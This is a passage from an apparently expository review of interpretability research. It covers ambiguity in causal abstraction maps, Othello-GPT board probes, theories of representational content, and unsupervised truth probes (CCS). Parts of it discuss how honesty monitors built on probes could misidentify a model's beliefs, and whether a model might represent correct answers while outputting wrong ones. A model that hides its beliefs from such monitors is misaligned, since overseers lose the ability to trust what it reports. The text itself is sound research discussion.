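The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity and measured accuracy on held-out data. The most complex maps were reversible neural networks, whose layers can run backwards to turn the transformed coordinates back into activations.

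The hierarchical equality experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. Linear maps did much worse in the deeper layers, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but a ten-layer reversible map reached close to perfect accuracy in all three. The earlier result therefore seems to reflect the limits of rotations rather than where the network computes L and R, as it had first appeared to.

They then tried an untrained, randomly initialised network. It answers at chance, so it cannot be running the algorithm, but the most complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy. Geiger and colleagues had run a similar check with rotations, found no improvement over chance in small random networks, and concluded that their method could not create new behaviour out of random structure. But in their own results, accuracy rose once the random network's layers were orders of magnitude wider than its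 16-dimensional input, and a non-linear map needs only 16 neurons to raise accuracy above chance.

One algorithm, which stores the first object's identity, stayed at about 50% under every map, including the non-linear one. The theorem implies that a better map should exist, and Sutter and colleagues found signs of the identity in the activations, so they attribute the failure to the non-linear map, a reversible network, being too small. A researcher with limited resources may therefore still see differences between algorithms, but those differences depend partly on the size of the map.

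The second task, indirect object identification, uses real language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names are ordered ABAB or ABBA. This example is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name. Copying the variable's value from an ABAB sentence should make the model output "Kristi" instead.

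Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest (160 and 410 million) learned the task. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to all the models, and the match was perfect at every size when the models were randomly initialised. For the small models, the match was worse after training than before, possibly because training concentrates their activations in a few directions, which makes them harder to distinguish.

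The largest model also shows how the result depends on the map during training. It begins to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | Accuracy over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer non-linear | near perfect throughout, even before training |
| Four-layer non-linear | high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- and two-layer non-linear | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | follows the model's own performance, and approaches perfect only at the end |

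When a random network scores 100%, the score comes from its map, so it is hard to tell how much of a trained network's score under the same map comes from the network itself.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of ambiguity even without exotic maps. It used networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possible explanation, and counted how many passed the field's own tests.

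Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The researchers count 56 ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, using formulas up to three gates deep. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first.

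They worked in both directions that interpretability researchers use. In one, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and then listed the ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for sets of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate gates with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Each direction left two questions open.

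| What the researchers held fixed | What still varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's behaviour | The circuit that produces it | 85 circuits |
| A single circuit | The gates its neurons compute | 535.8 readings on average |
| Perfect accuracy under swaps | The algorithm | Both candidates passed |
| A single algorithm | The neurons that hold its variables | 159 placements, over the two candidates |

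In total, the researchers found 45,543 explanations from the circuits and 159 from the algorithms. The full number is higher, because they counted explanations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as one, and they left gates spread over several neurons out of the circuit search.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the exercise with other logic gates and layer widths. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

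The counts include both serious and slight disagreements. Two explanations count as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they put the same gate in different neurons. A guarantee that a network computes some concept before it answers could still hold if the explanations disagree only about which neurons are involved, although a monitor that reads the concept off particular neurons might fail. The guarantee could not hold under both explanations if only one of their algorithms contains the concept.

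It is also unclear how far results on XOR carry over to large models. Méloux and colleagues studied a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons before its small final layers. They could enumerate circuits only in the small final layers, where they found 3,209. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

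### Reasons for preferring some maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store information in linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts in activation space). Researchers who look for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones rely on a version of this hypothesis. If it is correct, the restriction to linear maps is justified regardless of which algorithm researchers want to find. The restriction also fits how networks compute. A layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can extract a linearly stored variable in one step, whereas a ten-layer map may carry out computations that the network never performs.

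The evidence that networks represent concepts linearly is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation that assigns two coordinates to the variable could still isolate it, but other studies report structure that linear methods miss. Using linear maps to test the hypothesis would also assume what is being tested. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score followed the model's real performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

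Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not make the map unique. Méloux and colleagues counted placements that assign variables to sets of neurons. These placements are a special case of linear maps, so a researcher who allows all linear maps has at least as many to choose from. In the invented network, the two candidate beliefs, u and v, are both single coordinates, so requiring a linear map rules out neither.

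Another option is to accept non-linear maps but penalise them for complexity, since a simpler map can plausibly do less of the computation itself. The results for the largest Pythia model support this. An eight-layer map could not distinguish a trained network from a random one, while simpler maps fitted well only after training. But nobody has established how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a linear map scores 0.90 and a two-layer map scores 0.99, it is not obvious which to believe. Researchers had the same debate about probes, and proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or penalising the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues say that debate was never resolved. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage and some trade-off between accuracy and complexity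 elsewhere. Simplicity did not settle the choice for Méloux and colleagues either, who ask whether a completely different explanation should be dismissed because it uses one more node.

Requiring the map to work on new inputs is better justified than either of these, because a guarantee about deployment needs such a map anyway. It also targets the weakness in the proof, since a lookup table gives no output for inputs that are not in it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in an experiment on indirect object identification, the learned map's accuracy fell to a low level. That test would have shown that the map was a memorised pattern.

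How many maps the test excludes depends on how much the new inputs differ from the training data. The maps that fitted random networks also did well on held-out data, as long as those data resembled the training set. Someone has to decide which differences the map should still work across, such as new names, new languages or new kinds of request. In the XOR network, the test can't exclude any of the 45,543 readings, because the truth table has only four rows and all the readings fit every row. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of readings.

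Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough, even if rival explanations exist. They point to a dispute over distributed alignment search, in which critics argued that its interventions can activate pathways that are dormant in normal operation, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the explanations still predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change what a model does, but it helps less with a guarantee of honesty, because two maps that predict the same outputs can disagree about whether the guarantee is met.

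In the newest of these proposals, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to choose or describe one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both. To estimate whether the models share an interpretation, they make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if they always do and close to 1 if they do not.

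The method works well on networks whose algorithm is known. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 networks from each. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of language models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. If the approach holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

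However, it does not remove the need to restrict the map. Sun and Toneva define the networks that implement an interpretation relative to a chosen class of maps. They accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as the extreme case, in which the class contains every map and an interpretation places no constraint on the networks that implement it. Their upper bound on the distance between two interpretations grows with the range of networks that can implement each one, so a permissive class makes similar activations much weaker evidence of a shared interpretation. They compare activations with linear functions, mainly because these take little computation, and note that other choices are possible. To make variants of the language models, they also relied on circuits that earlier researchers had identified, although Méloux and colleagues had shown that a network can contain many such circuits.

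The theorem still holds in this later work. Allowing only linear maps, penalising complex maps and testing maps on new inputs all narrow the choice, but none of these restrictions singles out one map. Because the theorem is valid for unrestricted maps, anyone replying to it has to justify a particular restriction. Requiring maps to generalise to new inputs comes closest to being justified, because it follows from the purpose of a guarantee. Interpretive equivalence also does not name the variables. Two models might share an interpretation that nobody has written down, and a developer who wanted to guarantee that either model is honest would still have to say which part of that interpretation corresponds to belief.

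## The board inside Othello-GPT and the philosophers' theories of content

A theory of content is a philosophical account of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. If two grounding maps fit a network equally well, such a theory could give a reason to prefer one of them. Othello-GPT, a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, is a convenient test case for these theories. Anyone can work out the true board position from the list of moves, so there is no dispute about the facts the network might be representing.

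In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times since a player placed it.

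### Recovering the board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-style network on transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The transcripts contain no rules, no picture of the board and no mention of colour. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games between people.

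On games outside the training data, the version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained it again. Its error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%.

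Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes misread at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misread only 1.7% in the seventh layer, compared with 25.4% at best on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

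To test whether the network uses the board, they also chose one square in a partial game and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network otherwise tended to restore the original disc. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with those moves and counted both illegal predictions and missed legal moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

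*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The same kind of concern applies to the nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues. For Othello-GPT, the probes' poor results on an untrained network are evidence against it, and so are the interventions. In 2023, researchers found a simpler probe, which is better evidence than either.

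### "Mine or yours" instead of "black or white"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games but changed the concept vocabulary, labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Vocabulary | Accuracy in the best layer |
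|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let s be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then c = s × m. If the network stores s and m along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover c. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time, since about 53% of squares in the data are empty. The linear probes for black and white may therefore have detected little more than which squares were occupied.

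Nanda and colleagues also simplified the interventions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", they added a single vector to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. Adding the "empty" vector erased a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an intervention. If their account is correct, the same vector that makes a disc black on black's turn makes it white on white's turn.

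The choice of vocabulary and map family can decide whether a guarantee holds. Suppose somebody wanted to certify that the network does not represent the colour of discs, as a developer might want to do for an applicant's sex in a hiring model. An auditor who allowed only linear maps would find almost no trace of colour, while one who allowed a small nonlinear probe would recover it from the same activations with 98.7% accuracy.

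Nanda and colleagues describe the original labels as an example of researchers projecting their preconceptions onto a model. They also doubt that "linear" always has a clear meaning. For example, Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance between two bodies. A neuron that held this value could count as either a nonlinear representation of the distance or a linear representation of the squared distance.

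Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured the same network against a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so it recovered most of what captures add. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers found a linear board even in models with one layer and one attention head. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) objects that separate linear probes don't treat squares and colours as distinct concepts, and proposes probes that do, which adds further candidate maps.

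Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves can sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this becomes more common towards the end. But editing the board changed the predictions even in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. The researchers suggest that the network may contain several circuits, some of which predict legal moves late in the game without using the whole board.

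### Content as correlation

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that questions like these need conceptual as well as experimental work. They point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle and what it represents the content. In Othello-GPT, a direction in activation space is the vehicle, and its content might be that the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move. Experiments can locate a vehicle and trace its effects, but determining what it represents requires a theory of content.

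Informational theories hold that a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT to connect these theories with probing, since a successful probe is evidence that the activations carry information about the probed feature. The standard measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

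What Othello-GPT represents depends on which internal state we treat as the vehicle of content. Suppose an occupied square is equally likely to be black or white, whoever moves next, and either player is equally likely to move next. There is then one bit of uncertainty about the square's colour. Learning m alone removes none of it, because "mine" means black half the time and white the other half, but learning m and s together removes all of it. On an informational theory, the direction m therefore represents "mine or yours" but not "black or white", while the whole activation vector represents both.

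The whole vector also carries far more information than anyone would want to count as content. The list of moves determines the board, so any network that maps different lists of moves to different vectors carries complete information about the board. Sutter and colleagues showed that untrained transformers do this. By this measure, an untrained network that nearly always predicts illegal moves would represent the position perfectly. A defender of the theory can count only information that a simple probe can extract, or that the network uses, but either restriction adds a condition unrelated to correlation.

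The informational approach also has difficulty explaining errors. For Fred Dretske, one of its leading proponents, a state can carry the information that a disc is black only if the disc is black. If representing a fact required carrying information in this sense, no network could represent the board wrongly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that other notions of information allow for error. Dretske himself later appealed to what a state is for to account for error.

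### Content as a function acquired in training

Teleosemantic theories, which Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, where the function comes from natural selection or learning. A state can fail at its function, so it can misrepresent. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of a frog that snaps at small black flying things. The habit persisted because these things tended to be nutritious, so a frog that catches an inedible speck has made a mistake.

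Training takes the place of evolution in a network. It strengthened whatever helped Othello-GPT predict the next move, and "mine or yours" is the more useful description for doing that. The "mine or yours" description determines the legal moves by itself, while a black-and-white description also needs whose turn it is. If we swap all the colours and let the other player move, the legal moves and the "mine or yours" description both stay the same. This reason for preferring Nanda and colleagues' vocabulary does not rely on linear probes.

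Training history still leaves several candidates for what a direction represents. It might have the function of indicating that a disc is "mine", or that the disc can serve as one end of a capture. The version trained on random games involved no physical discs, because a program generated the transcripts from the rules. The direction could be about a variable in that program, a position in an abstract game, or a pattern in lists of squares. All three would have helped equally in predicting the next move.

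In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this approach to large language models. They restate Harnad's symbol grounding problem for vectors and distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding": reference to things in the world, links to sensing and acting, relations between words, mutual understanding in conversation, and links to stored knowledge. They consider reference the core of the problem.

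*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises Coelho Mollo and Millière's view as follows. A vector refers to something if it stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that vectors in some language models meet both conditions, particularly in models fine-tuned with human feedback. They also argue that having images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to meet them.

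Williams explains why human feedback could make a difference. Training on text rewards probable words, whether or not they are true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people had not heard and kept writing "Warsaw". A model that answered "Warsaw" would succeed at the task of predicting text but fail at the task of answering correctly. Human raters can penalise an answer because it is false, so training on their ratings can give internal states the function of tracking facts. However, raters can only penalise what they recognise as false, so the same training history also fits a state whose function is to track what raters believe.

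Othello-GPT was trained on game transcripts, without raters. In random games, every legal move is equally likely to come next, so predicting the transcript is the same task as following the rules. The two tasks differ in championship games, where good players avoid many legal moves. Li and colleagues measured how much each square's state affected the model's prediction of a move. In the version trained on random games, almost all of the influence came from the squares that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, which is consistent with a function that involves strategy as well as legality.

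Rhee agrees that causal history matters but objects to the idea that each representation is attached to one object. He argues that reference depends on a wider pattern of use, including how speakers draw distinctions, make inferences and accept corrections. Othello-GPT is a small-scale example, because the state for E6 affects which moves are legal only in combination with the states of other squares on the same lines. It is therefore hard to say what that state does without describing the rest of the board.

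Some experimental evidence suggests that the board depends on what training rewards. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward a computation at one move for helping with predictions at later moves. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model, as we would expect if the ordinary model tracks the board partly because doing so helps it predict later moves. But the myopic model's training was also less stable and its predictions were worse, so the difference may be due to poor training in general.

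### The Swampman objection

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks like Davidson, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On a teleosemantic theory, his internal states therefore represent nothing. Similarly, a computer could draw 25 million random weights that happened to match those of Othello-GPT. The random network would predict the same moves, and every probe and intervention would give the same result. The origin of a network's weights therefore seems irrelevant to predicting what it will do next.

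Defenders can answer that such coincidences never happen. Every network that anyone might want to certify has a training history, and copying its weights to another computer does not break the link to that history. They can also say that the history provides the standard of correctness, and that without such a standard a state might behave oddly but could not be wrong.

These answers are reasonable for a philosophical theory, but they cause two problems for an auditor. A guarantee that a model never asserts what it believes to be false would be trivially true of the accidental copy, because the copy would have no beliefs, even though it would produce the same sentences as the original. An outside auditor who had a model's weights but no record of its training could not apply the theory.

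Researchers can get a standard of correctness without appealing to a network's history by choosing a task and measuring success at it. According to Williams, the philosopher Harding is willing to stipulate the task in this way. The accidental copy would then represent the board just as Othello-GPT does, but the content would depend partly on which task the researcher chose.

### Content as matching structure

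Structural theories hold that a set of states represents a domain when relations among the states mirror relations among the parts of the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. These theories are attractive for language models because the models have no direct contact with most of what they write about. Williams describes evidence that the activations for colour words are related to each other in roughly the same way as the colours themselves.

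Newman's argument applies here, because almost any collection of states matches almost any domain under some relation. Othello-GPT is an example of how easily a match can arise. Li and colleagues drew lines between the vectors that their probe used for neighbouring squares. The drawing looks somewhat like the board's grid for the trained networks, and like a more jumbled grid for an untrained network.

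Williams adds two conditions to rule out matches that play no role in what the system does. First, the network's processing must be sensitive to the relations in question. If slight differences in colour among a person's neurons happened to mirror something in the environment, they would not represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances between states of a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

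The grid of probe vectors has not passed these tests. The interventions on Othello-GPT changed the state of individual squares, not the geometric relations between the vectors for different squares, so they don't show that the network uses the grid. The evidence better supports a match between the network's whole internal states and whole board positions, since changing an internal state to fit another position makes the network predict the moves that are legal in that position.

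Even a structure that the network uses can fit the board in more than one way. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it across either long diagonal, leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. Someone who knew the pattern of the transcripts but not the notation could therefore assign the 60 move words to squares in at least four ways. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the link between each word and its square as a convention, one of the "bridge principles" that connect the model to the game. The names of the colours are also a convention. But exchanging "mine" and "yours" would give the wrong legal moves, because players can capture only their opponent's discs.

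Structure can still narrow the choice considerably. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, reporting up to 99% accuracy, and found that the seven models had learned similar features.

Williams also warns that a network's states may match the world only because they match patterns in text that resemble the world. A model could store the fact that "Paris" often appears near "France" without representing the relation between a country and its capital. He suggests an experiment on cases where the word statistics differ from the true relation. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers would adjust the activations towards the true relation in some runs and towards the word statistics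 in others, and see which adjustment improves performance more. He cites a partial test by Chen and colleagues, who pushed the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates and found that two language models became worse at naming the country. They did not test whether word statistics could explain the result instead.

Li and colleagues ran something close to the full experiment on Othello-GPT. Half of their test cases were positions that no legal game can reach, so no transcript could contain statistics about them. The network still predicted the right moves for the edited boards, with an average of 0.06 errors per board. Matching whole transcripts cannot explain this result, though the network may have combined statistics about small parts of the board.

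### Content as the best interpretation

Interpretationist theories, which Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended in different forms, start with the whole system. On this view, a system represents whatever we would ascribe to it in the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of what it does. We usually ascribe beliefs and desires to people, but what we ascribe to Othello-GPT could be states of the board.

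One interpreter could explain a prediction by saying that the network takes the disc on E6 to be black and black to be the next to move. Another could say that it takes the disc to be "mine". The second explanation is simpler because one rule covers both players, but the two explanations predict the same moves. Davidson compared harmless choices between interpretations to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison fits here as long as each interpreter tracks whose turn it is, because each can then convert the other's description into their own.

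Interpreters could disagree more seriously about whether to ascribe a board to Othello-GPT at all. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the case for doing so with an analogy. Something that cannot see your Othello board keeps calling out legal moves, and you then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. You would naturally conclude that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the board.

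*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) provides evidence against ascribing a board. It fine-tuned models that had learned to play legal Othello on small sets of new, randomly generated outputs, then checked how the models extended these to other games. A model that relied on the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position, but the models did this poorly. Ascribing a board works very well if an interpreter has to make sense only of the predicted moves, but much less well if the interpretation must also cover what the models learn next. The theory does not specify how much of a system's possible behaviour an interpretation must cover.

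### Harding's three tests

The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three testable criteria for representation, which Yetman (2025) quotes in *Representation in large language models*. Each criterion concerns a property Z, such as the state of a square, and a task D, such as predicting legal moves.

| Criterion | How to test it | Result for Othello-GPT |
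|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about Z | Train probes to predict Z, then compare their accuracy on new inputs with a baseline | A linear probe reads "mine", "yours" or "empty" with 99.6% accuracy |
| Use: the system uses that information to perform D | Change the information about Z in the activations and see whether performance on D changes to match | Flipping a disc leaves 0.10 errors relative to the new board, against 2.72 without the edit |
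| Misrepresentation: the activations could be wrong about Z | Find or create a case in which they indicate the wrong value | After an edit, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board but not in the actual game |

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between information and use. It treats the claim that a feature becomes readable from a representation as separate from the claim that later computation uses it.

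The tests also require judgement about how powerful a probe to use, because a powerful probe may decode information that the network itself can't use. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where if a child can follow the clues then surely an adult can, but the success of someone cleverer than you is little evidence that you could follow them. Harding therefore recommends taking the smallest successful probe from each of several families. In Othello-GPT, this supports reading the squares as "mine or yours", which needs only a linear probe.

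Yetman illustrates the limits of behavioural evidence with a driver, Maha, who picks up her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule such as always turning right. Her arrival fits all three explanations. To tell such explanations apart in a network, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content.

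This last requirement makes some interventions much better evidence than others. If researchers delete a group of activations and a network's predictions get worse, they may only have damaged the network. When they flip one disc and the network switches to the moves that are legal on the new board, general damage is a poor explanation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes an intermediate test, in which researchers make a representation less accurate and check whether the model's answers get correspondingly worse.

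Yetman disagrees with Harding on two points. He drops the misrepresentation criterion because an inaccurate representation can still lead to success, as when a driver uses only the highways on a map that is otherwise wrong. He also objects to tying representation to one task, since a map of Toronto should help its owner travel between any two points in the city, not just along one route. His own conditions therefore require that a state support robust behaviour, which persists despite small changes in circumstances.

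This difference affects whether Othello models count as representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) forced Li and colleagues' two networks to depart from the moves they would have chosen. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately, even though nearly 95% of its predictions had been legal in ordinary games. The models in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* made poor use of the board on new tasks. A model may therefore represent the board for the task of predicting moves, as Harding's criteria allow, without meeting Yetman's broader standard.

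### How much the disagreement matters

The four families of theories base content on different facts. The accidental copy of Othello-GPT has the same correlations, structure and behaviour as the original, but it has no content on a teleosemantic theory. An untrained network may carry complete information about the board without having any function. One might conclude that philosophy does not supply a single correct map, because we would still have to choose between the theories.

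Williams and colleagues partly answer this by questioning the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the only real one, and different ways of dividing up a network may suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. This argument is persuasive for "black or white" and "mine or yours", because anyone can convert one into the other. It helps less with the two candidate beliefs u and v, because choosing between them decides whether the invented network is honest.

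A stronger reply is that the theories lead to many of the same experiments. Harding starts from information and Williams from structure, but both ask researchers to change an internal state and measure the effect on performance, a similarity Williams notes. A teleosemantic theorist also needs evidence that a state carries the relevant information and contributes to success, and an interpretationist can use the same interventions to choose between explanations. All of them would have reason to reject a map that fits the activations but plays no part in what the network does. Each approach supports the same reading of "mine or yours", because one direction carries the information, training rewarded it, the labels cannot be exchanged, and it gives the simplest explanation of the moves.

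Much of this agreement depends on having an independent record of the board, and we have no such record of what a language model believes. Li and colleagues could tell that a probe had misread a square, or that an edited state was wrong about the game, because a short program computes the true position from the moves.

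## Probes for truth and belief

To check that a model never asserts what it believes to be false, an auditor has to compare the model's statements with its beliefs. Researchers usually look for these beliefs by training a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But the labels record what people know, and the model may be unaware of some of those facts or mistaken about them. Labels are also unavailable for questions that nobody can answer, where a probe for belief would be most useful.

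Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a feature that tracks truth without using labels. They reasoned that if a model takes a statement to be true, it should take the negation to be false, and that few other features would follow this pattern. Searching for a feature that does might therefore reveal what the model knows, even if the researchers don't know it.

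### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the two groups of activations is whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", so they remove it by subtracting each group's average from its members. A linear probe then turns each resulting vector into a probability, p⁺ or p⁻, that the text is true.

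Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so the other term rewards confidence. It is zero only when the probe gives one of the two texts a probability of 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Neither term depends on which answer is correct.

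This also means the loss cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe gets at least 50%.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested six language models on ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying film reviews and choosing the right ending for a story. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, leaving out one model that had been trained on nine of the datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

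In an experiment closer to the question of honesty, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which could mean that the model still represented the right answers but did not output them. However, the models behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct, so UnifiedQA may just have been confused by an unfamiliar prefix. CCS held up only on activations from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test the method on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

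### A loss that any feature can satisfy

The CCS loss does not single out truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has zero loss, but its outputs show only which questions contain a k. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort 1,000 questions into two groups, and each corresponds to a probe with zero loss.

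Like Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps, this proof shows that the unwanted maps exist. It does not show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. CCS might still work if truth were the most prominent feature a linear probe could pick up, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would pick up other features instead.

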